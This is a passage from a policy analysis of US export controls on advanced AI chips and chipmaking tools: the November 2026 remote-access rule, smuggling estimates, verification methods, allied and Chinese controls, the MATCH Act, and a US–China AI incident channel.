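The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed a similar gap much sooner. The 2022 rule covered chips going to China, so a Chinese company could still buy them for a subsidiary in Singapore. On 17 November 2023, BIS began requiring a licence for sales to Chinese-headquartered companies wherever they were located, according to its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). Even then, the subsidiary needed no licence to rent the same chips from a nearby company.

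Officials tried to monitor the rental market. The executive order on AI that President Trump revoked in January 2025 had called for American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers and report when those customers trained large models. According to Export Compliance Daily (2024), BIS created a scheme in October 2024 to pre-approve foreign data centres, and the scheme required the host country to give security assurances. Approved operators had to keep inventory logs and report twice a year.

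The AI Diffusion Rule moved the 2023 requirement for Chinese companies abroad to another part of the regulations, so the requirement was one of the controls left in doubt when BIS stopped enforcing the rule. Holland & Knight (2026) explains that exporters asked whether it still applied, and BIS took more than a year to confirm that it did. The Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg alert *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) adds that genuine data centre operators could keep using the chips they had.

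The Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS explicit power over remote use, had passed the House but was still pending in July 2026. BIS issued its rule without that power, relying on ECRA and controlling the hardware.

The lack of a statute therefore does not explain the delay. BIS could have controlled hardware in this way in 2022. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) points out that BIS could also have attached cloud restrictions to chip licences. The bill would still add something, because the new rule applies to shipments to and within foreign countries, and so probably does not reach a data centre in the United States that rents chips to Chinese customers.

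### What the November 2026 rule requires

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the licence requirement for data centres that serve companies headquartered in China, Macau or an embargoed country also covers those companies' foreign subsidiaries and access through an intermediary. The requirement applies only if the exporter knows that the data centre will provide these customers with "significant" computing power. BIS will judge applications case by case, so it may approve some.

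"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure that BIS also used in its H200 rule. An H200 performs about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of about 15,800. The limit is therefore

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H200s.

That is less than 1 per cent of the 100,000 GPUs in the largest American training runs that CSIS described. The rule adds together data centres that share work over a network, to stop operators from splitting a large cluster on paper. But a customer might rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected companies. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that start-ups are already training models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. Those models are small, but the method is improving.

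The rule also covers chips inside foreign-made servers, however small the American share of the product, according to Morrison Foerster. Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the limit must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster thinks some of the rule's claims about the legality of those earlier services are contestable, and BIS's opinions of 2009 and 2014 support that view.

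Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt. This exemption could be hard to police, because an inspector cannot easily tell whether a social media company's GPUs are being used to recommend videos or to train a language model. Ansari reports that software can recognise AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. But nobody has systematically tested it on customers who are trying to disguise their work, and enforcing the exemption requires telling one kind of AI from another.

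Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil even if they know of no Chinese customer, because the Commerce Department sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports, according to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. The commerce secretary can add countries to the list. The department also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower status in the export control system.

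The data centre test is weak because it depends on what an exporter knows about its customer's customers. The licence requirement for these five countries makes up for this because BIS can ask questions about an application before the chips leave.

Losing access to rented chips affects a developer sooner than a ban on buying chips, because there is no delivery to wait for. If BIS refuses licences to existing services in February 2027, and a new model takes 6 to 18 months to develop and train, the refusal could start to weaken Chinese models between August 2027 and August 2028. A similar rule in October 2023 would have had this effect about three years earlier.

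### How many chips are diverted

Renting chips abroad was lawful, unlike diversion, in which someone exports chips to an approved buyer or country and the chips then go to one for which the export would have needed a licence.

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a 2025 CNAS report by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, estimates that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. This widely cited estimate is based on press reports and other public evidence. Ten thousand chips would hardly matter to China's AI industry, but 140,000 would be enough to match one of the largest American training runs if a single developer could collect them all in one place.

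The *Financial Times* later used sales contracts, company filings and interviews to estimate that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's chips reached China in the three months after the April 2025 restrictions on the H20. At that pace, smugglers would move $4 billion worth a year. Amodei thought they could hide $1 billion worth but not $10 billion.

Criminal cases show how diversion may work, but an indictment contains only allegations. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the men allegedly replaced servers that had already gone to China with dummies carrying copied labels and serial numbers, and one of them allegedly posed as a law firm's assistant during an inspection.

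The case of Megaspeed, a large buyer of Nvidia chips, is less advanced. Stan reports that American officials suspect the company of passing chips on. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports of deals with Nvidia totaling $12 billion and says that some of those chips may have gone to China. Neither account reports a finding that Megaspeed or anyone connected with it broke the law.

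Stan calls Megaspeed a Singapore company, while Johnson calls it Chinese. If its ultimate parent were in China, its purchases would have needed a licence since November 2023, even if the chips never moved. If its parent were elsewhere, investigators would have to show that chips went to a prohibited place or buyer. Renting chips to Chinese customers without moving them was generally lawful until November 2026.

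### What BIS can check

BIS had a budget of about $190 million in 2025, when one export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia. The Trump administration has asked Congress for $450 million for the 2027 fiscal year. Avellar and Grunewald think even this would not fully close the gap, which they also attribute to outdated technology.

Licensing has also been slow. Reuters reported in August 2025 that thousands of applications were stuck, and quoted an official who called the backlog the longest in more than three decades. The November 2026 rule will add applications for five more countries. If BIS cannot process them promptly, the delay will block harmless sales along with dangerous ones.

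BIS also has no list of where the chips are. Its licence and shipping records show how many chips a company has received over time, but not how many it still has, and the ordinary record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs. An inspector who finds 5,000 chips in a data centre may therefore be unable to tell that there should be 8,000.

Resale makes controls harder to enforce. Nvidia sells many chips through server makers and distributors, which supply many small resellers worldwide. Nvidia is not liable for a later diversion unless it knew about the plan, although it may not deliberately avoid finding out. The reseller is liable under American law, but BIS may need a foreign government's help to see the reseller's records.

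### Checks that could start within a year

Avellar and Grunewald describe ten ways to check on exported chips that they believe could be in place within about a year. They rate each by how reliably it would catch state-backed buyers, front companies and professional brokers. The ratings are based on their own judgement, not on tests.

| Method | Rating | A way to defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing chips through export documents | Low | Forge the documents |
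| Inspecting data centres in person | High | Install dummy servers |
| Watching through fixed cameras | Medium | Substitute AI-generated video |
| Directing staff on a live video tour | Medium | Stage the scene |
| Recalling randomly chosen chips | High | Swap serial numbers |
| Timing a chip's replies to a known server | High | Take over the server |
| Checking customers more thoroughly | Medium | Hide the owners behind other companies |
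| Auditing those customer checks | Medium | Leave a customer out of the report |
| Comparing declared use with the customer's business | Low | Set up a plausible front company |
| Auditing how much computing power cloud customers use | Medium | Split the work among providers |

In a random recall, BIS would choose serial numbers and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to an American embassy or similar office. If a share f of the chips is missing, n requests will find at least one missing chip with probability

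1 − (1 − f)^n.

If a tenth of the chips are missing, asking to see 30 chosen at random will reveal the problem about 96 per cent of the time. A data centre with 10,000 chips could spare 30 without much disruption, since operators already replace faulty ones. But BIS would first need a registry of serial numbers and owners, and embassy staff who can recognise a fake chip.

Timing replies would allow more frequent checks. A server at a known location sends a coded message that only a particular chip can answer. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply after t seconds means that the chip is within

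distance = (speed of light × t) ÷ 2.

If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it is no more than 750 kilometres away. Hong Kong is about 2,600 kilometres away, so a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. A slow reply proves much less, because the network may be busy. If inspectors allow for slow networks, a smuggler with a fast private connection can use that allowance to make a distant chip look closer. The method also cannot locate a chip that is still in a warehouse.

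Researchers have built a basic version for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Ansari, citing the same earlier research, puts setup and maintenance at less than $1 million over several years. Both estimates are tiny compared with Nvidia's chip sales.

Most of the ten methods would rely on exporters or independent auditors, because BIS has too few staff. No system for accrediting such auditors exists yet. One year is an estimate of what is feasible if the government starts promptly, and the history of remote access gives little reason to expect that.

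### Features that must be in the chip

Other methods need new hardware, such as tamper-resistant meters that count a chip's calculations or switches that disable a chip when its authorisation expires. Ansari cites an estimate that the meters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If work began in December 2026, the meters would become widespread some time between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

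A manufacturer can add some features to chips it has already sold. The H100 has built-in secret keys that let it prove its identity, so new software could make it respond to location checks. It also has counters that record its calculations, but engineers designed these for finding faults, and an owner could tamper with them.

The larger difficulty is getting the owner to install the update. An honest data centre might install it to keep its supply of chips, but a smuggler has no reason to. The seller could force the update only if the chip stopped working without a renewed authorisation, and the manufacturer would have to build in that feature. One proposal would cut an unauthorised chip to 1 per cent of its normal performance.

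A government that wants to be able to trace or disable chips in the 2030s therefore has to decide years beforehand, even if it wants to keep allowing sales for now. Being able to disable chips remotely would make it much safer to hold controls in reserve, but buyers may refuse a chip that Washington can turn off, and Chinese regulators were already suspicious of the H20.

The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require location checks on exported advanced chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously in March 2026, the latest step that Avellar and Grunewald record. The bill calls for techniques that are feasible when it becomes law, which suggests timing software rather than new hardware. Even if Congress passes it, smugglers could keep using older chips that lack the software.

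### Whether early controls teach the enforcer

These delays suggest a reason to act early, even if some companies get around the control. Officials can see how companies do it and improve the rule, which is practice they don't get if the power goes unused.

Some of the record supports this. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rewrote its chip thresholds after Nvidia designed products to fit under them. Its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) added checks on the factories that make and package chips for other companies, and the November 2026 rule tightened those checks again. In the same rule, BIS anticipates several ways of evading it, such as linking small data centres or changing customers after delivery. By contrast, the Commerce Department had never used its interim power over emerging technologies before June 2026,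 and its first attempt cut off every user of two models.

The remote-access gap stayed open for 49 months after the October 2022 rule, although experts had described it within ten weeks. BIS took only 13 months to deal with Chinese subsidiaries abroad. The remote-access gap stayed open because BIS had not decided to act, and more experience of evasion would not necessarily have led it to do so. *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (Select Committee on the CCP, 2026) quotes the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, as saying that China had exploited such loopholes "for years".

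It is also unclear how much of BIS's experience went into the solution. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. They may have consulted BIS staff, but BIS was not simply correcting its own rule. Four years of enforcement also did not give BIS an inventory of exported chips, and smugglers were learning during that time.

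Early controls may still help by attracting funding. Congress is unlikely to pay for a large inspection force that has nothing to inspect, and the request to more than double BIS's budget came after years of complaints about smuggling. This makes it harder to prepare first, because Congress may not fund the necessary inspectors and records until a control is in force.

The 49 months are therefore a poor guide to how long the next control will take. A government that decided quickly could have closed this gap much sooner, but it would still have needed inspectors and a chip registry to enforce the rule. Officials could start building that registry without blocking more sales. The monthly reports on American companies' chips in the five newly restricted countries could provide some of the data, if BIS has the staff to check them.

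## Whether to wait for allies and rivals to agree

BIS could not easily stop a Dutch engineer from repairing a Dutch machine in Shanghai, even with all the inspectors it wants. The foreign direct product rule lets the United States claim authority over such a machine, but enforcing the claim against an ally's company requires that ally's help, or at least its tolerance. A government can therefore restrict its own companies at once and hope that others follow, though foreign competitors may take the business in the meantime. Or it can let sales continue until everyone agrees, which gives the buyer time to stock up.

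CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* estimates that after the October 2022 export controls, China would probably have needed decades to replace American machines by itself, but as little as a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. Dutch and Japanese companies had mostly avoided competing with American toolmakers, because a rival machine could cost billions to develop and win only a small share of the market. Once the Americans had to leave China, a competitor could hope to win the whole Chinese market. On this estimate, the United States might have had only a year or two to bring its allies in.

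### Dutch and Japanese controls on chipmaking machines

The United States had been pressing the Dutch and Japanese governments for some time. The Dutch stopped granting licences to export EUV machines to China in 2019. Thubron's *Netherlands and Japan agree to restrict export of chipmaking tools to China* describes the January 2023 agreement as the end of two years of negotiations, which would put their start in early 2021. With no deal in sight by October 2022, BIS imposed controls alone.

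CSIS gives two reasons for that choice. Chinese chipmakers were buying machines as fast as they could because they expected controls. American officials also wanted to prove that the United States would accept the same costs it asked of its allies. On 6 January 2023, War on the Rocks' *How to Win Friends and Choke China’s Chip Supply* (2023) still called the policy a "risky gamble" that no other country had joined. Later that month, Fortune (2023) carried an Associated Press report that Japan and the Netherlands had agreed to take part.

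| Date | Step | Time since the American rule |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | The United States restricts machines and servicing | None |
| Late January 2023 | Japan and the Netherlands agree to join | Under 4 months |
| March 2023 | Both governments announce their plans | 5 to 6 months |
| July 2023 | Japan's controls take effect | 9 months |
| September 2023 | Dutch controls take effect | 11 months |

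The allied controls arrived before competitors could have developed replacements, but Chinese factories used the eleven-month gap to buy existing Dutch and Japanese machines. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* cites a *Financial Times* analysis of Chinese customs data showing that China imported $5 billion of chipmaking equipment in June and July 2023, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022, and that most of it came from the Netherlands and Japan. The $2.1 billion increase is a rough measure of stockpiling, because it probably includes machines for older chips that the factories would have bought anyway and covers only two of the eleven months.

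Waiting for the allies would not have prevented this. If BIS had delayed its rule until September 2023, Chinese factories could have spent those eleven months buying American machines too. Ideally, all three countries would have started on the same day, but nearly two years of talks had not produced even an agreement in principle.

By acting first, the United States probably hastened that agreement, which came within four months of the American rule. The timing is only suggestive, because American officials had consulted allies while designing the rule and the talks may already have been close to success. Putting the agreement into force took about another six months. Both allied governments already had the legal powers they needed, so a lack of powers does not explain this delay. The Dutch government used a provision of European Union law that lets member states restrict exports for public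 security, although ASML had said that parliament would have to pass new laws. Japan used a trade law from 1949.

The allies also agreed to weaker controls than the United States had imposed. Kevin Wolf, who with Rasser had defended the timing of the October rule, told a Senate committee in February 2023 that Dutch and Japanese citizens could still support advanced chip factories in China under the deal. He also said that neither government would restrict sales to particular Chinese companies in the way the Entity List does. Reuters reported in July 2023 that Japan would not refuse licences by default.

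The gap between American and allied controls has lasted longest on maintenance. In 2025 the Trump administration negotiated with the Dutch and Japanese governments to stop ASML and Tokyo Electron staff from maintaining machines in China, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now* in the *Texas National Security Review*. In 2026, ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* reported that both countries still allowed this work, nearly four years after BIS had barred Americans from doing it. The Dutch did tighten their rules on sales, and in September 2024 began requiring their own licences for two older ASML machines.

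### CoCom and the Wassenaar Arrangement

During the Cold War, Western governments coordinated their export controls through a standing body, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which operated from 1949 to 1994. The United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan met in Paris to negotiate lists of technologies to keep from the Soviet bloc. They never formalized the arrangement in a treaty because some governments wanted to play down their discrimination against Soviet trade.

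CoCom's members revised their lists only every few years for most of that period, and an item could stay on a list long after controlling it had become pointless. In the 1980s the US Defense Department insisted on restricting personal computers that, as *The Economist* put it, "could be bought by anybody at a thousand different places". Members unwilling to wait for a revision could ask for an exception, and in the 1970s they asked for thousands a year. The Nixon administration let an American company sell the Soviet Union precision machines for making ball bearings, which probably improved the guidance of Soviet missiles. As Washington asked for more exceptions, other members did too.

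Some companies broke the rules. Toshiba Machine of Japan at first refused to sell the Soviets advanced milling machines, but reconsidered when it learned that French firms were selling similar ones. A Leningrad shipyard used the machines that Toshiba Machine and a Norwegian company supplied to make submarine propellers too quiet for NATO to track.

Even so, CoCom probably slowed the Soviet Union down. Maurice Mountain, who ran the Defense Department's export control effort, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. The department later calculated that Soviet theft and purchases had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years a decade later. Both estimates came from officials with an interest in stronger controls. *Hard Then, Harder Now* argues that the Soviet economy's inability to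 put foreign technology to use mattered more than the embargo. Chinese companies are much better at this, so comparable controls might delay them less.

CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, was never meant for a contest between great powers. Its 42 members include Russia but not China, and its founding document rules out targeting any state. Members keep a common list of sensitive goods, but each decides whether to approve its own exports. Adding an item requires every member's consent, and CSIS says it can take up to three years even in favourable conditions. Russia has said it will veto reforms to the list. Three years is about five times the average lag between Chinese and American AI models, so if a government waited for Wassenaar to agree on a control, it would arrive several generations of models too late.

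Smaller groups can move faster, as the Dutch and Japanese deal showed, but they face a problem that CoCom also had. American presidents repeatedly tightened and loosened controls to punish or reward Soviet conduct, and allies complained that Washington was using a security arrangement for its own diplomacy. The Trump administration's 2025 reversals on H20 chips and chip-design software, reportedly in return for Chinese concessions on critical minerals, are open to the same complaint. Washington will find it hard to ask the Netherlands to give up sales permanently for security while treating American restrictions as something to trade.

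### The MATCH Act

Congress is considering giving allies a deadline, a compromise between acting alone and waiting. The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act would write controls on chipmaking equipment into law, so that no president could lift them without Congress. As introduced on 2 April 2026, it gave allies 150 days to adopt equivalent rules, including on servicing. After that, the United States would apply the foreign direct product rule to their companies. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* reports that the bill would also have banned exports of deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines, the generation before EUV, to all of China.

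AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026) records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the MATCH Act on 22 April. The act's progress then depended on the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Shepardson and Freifeld's *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (2026) reports that a senior House Republican released the text of the defence bill on 8 December, including a version of the MATCH Act, and that the House could vote within days. Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under President Biden, told Shepardson and Freifeld that this version was softer than the original. It would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several advanced tools that companies may now sell to China.

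The servicing provisions could have the largest effect, because ASML and Tokyo Electron keep staff in Chinese factories to calibrate machines and replace worn parts. Some experts told ChinaTalk that all the machines would stop working within a year without this help. ChinaTalk doubts this, because most of the engineers are Chinese and could do the same job for another employer, and Chinese suppliers can make some of the parts. Lithography is the exception, since China has no comparable replacement for ASML's machines if they fail.

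A deadline also gives buyers time to stockpile. In the summer of 2023, China imported about $1 billion a month more chipmaking equipment than the year before. At that pace, 150 days of notice would let factories buy about $5 billion of extra machines and parts. They could not stockpile engineers' future labour, so a deadline works better for ending servicing than for ending sales.

The Dutch object to the principle as well as the cost. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise", according to *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), published by People's Daily Online, a Chinese state outlet with an interest in publicising the dispute. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reports that the Dutch trade minister was travelling to Washington that week to try to block the bill, and that Chinese customers provide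 about a fifth of ASML's revenue.

In 1982 the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. European governments told companies to carry on, and Reagan withdrew the order within months. ChinaTalk argues that allies would tolerate the MATCH Act more readily, because talks have gone on for years and the act would threaten particular companies rather than a country's energy supply. That is plausible, but the pipeline case shows that a threat against allies can fail outright, and a failure would make the next threat less believable.

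### China's own controls

China mostly built its export control powers before using them. CSIS counts at least five Chinese laws since 2020 that created economic weapons of this kind. The Export Control Law of 2020 lets Beijing require a licence for nearly anything whose use might endanger China's "national security or national interests". Regulations in October 2024 added an equivalent of the American Entity List. China can also apply its controls to particular countries and to goods outside its borders, which most American allies cannot do.

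China restricted rare earth exports in 2025, about five years after passing its general export control law, so it could respond to American tariffs and controls through an existing licensing system. This resembles what Winter and Bullock recommend, but China's system has a vague standard and little outside scrutiny, the features that critics of preparing powers in advance fear most.

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed extending its export controls to 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) explains that the draft covers installing a restricted model abroad but not using one through a website, app or programming interface. In June the US Commerce Department had taken the opposite view on remote use of Anthropic's models. The draft would also exempt technology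 that is already public, so it would not cover the weights Chinese developers have published.

Until a final list takes effect, exporters must register any export of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Officials should then know who is exporting what before they decide how strict to be. But registration alone can discourage exports if companies take it as a sign that refusals will follow.

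### How retaliation changes the value of waiting

In the worked example where a late control averts half the harm, acting now cost 10 and waiting cost 12. Suppose that retaliation adds 5 to the cost of any control. Acting now then costs 15. Waiting costs

0.2 × (10 + 5 + 50) = 13,

because the government provokes retaliation only if the danger proves real and it imposes the control. The prospect of retaliation has turned a case for acting into a case for waiting.

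That changes if the rival becomes better able to retaliate in the meantime. If retaliation would cost 15 later instead of 5, the expected cost of waiting rises to 0.2 × (10 + 15 + 50) = 15, and waiting no longer has an advantage. If retaliation would cost more than 40, the government would not impose the control even after learning that the danger was real, because the control and the retaliation together would cost more than the 50 of harm the control could prevent.

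China's response became more painful over time. In December 2022 it filed a complaint at the World Trade Organization and was preparing more than 1 trillion yuan ($143 billion) of support for its chip industry, according to Reuters' *U.S. consults with Japan, Netherlands on chip restrictions as China pushes back* (2022). By 2025 it was withholding minerals that American manufacturers needed. In this respect October 2022 was a good time to act, even if tariffs provoked the mineral restrictions. Waiting now makes sense only if the United States uses the time to find other suppliers of rare earths faster than China replaces American chips and machines.

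Allies have reason to fear Chinese retaliation. China's ambassador to the Netherlands warned that his country "won't just swallow" Dutch cooperation with the US controls. CSIS thinks the US, Dutch and Japanese governments kept the details of their 2023 deal secret partly to make China less inclined to retaliate. An ally has little reason to risk retaliation if it expects Washington to bargain away the US controls.

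A law like the MATCH Act could help here, because a president could not give up the restrictions in a trade deal. ChinaTalk suggests that China might also retaliate less if the president could blame Congress, but concedes that Beijing may not care which branch was responsible. But if the controls turned out to be a mistake, or China offered something valuable in return for lifting them, the president would have to persuade Congress to change the law.

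### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

An agreement among allies cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from training a dangerous model on chips it already has, so the United States needs China's cooperation to prevent that. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

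Such a channel would be most useful in the first hours of an incident. If an AI agent from a Chinese company broke into American hospital systems, Chinese officials could quickly say that it was an accident and describe how to shut the agent down. American officials could explain that a sudden control on a model was a response to a particular flaw, not the start of a wider embargo, which might make retaliation less likely. Officials can do this much faster if they already know whom to call and don't have to arrange a meeting first.

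Neither side can use the channel to verify what the other says. If China promised to stop a training run, American officials would have to rely on intelligence to check, because the two countries have not agreed on inspections and tamper-resistant meters in chips are years away. A government may also hesitate to report an accident that reveals what its laboratories can do or gives its rival grounds for a new restriction. Controls and talks can therefore work against each other. Chinese officials will be more willing to report a dangerous model if they do not expect Washington to respond by cutting off their chips.
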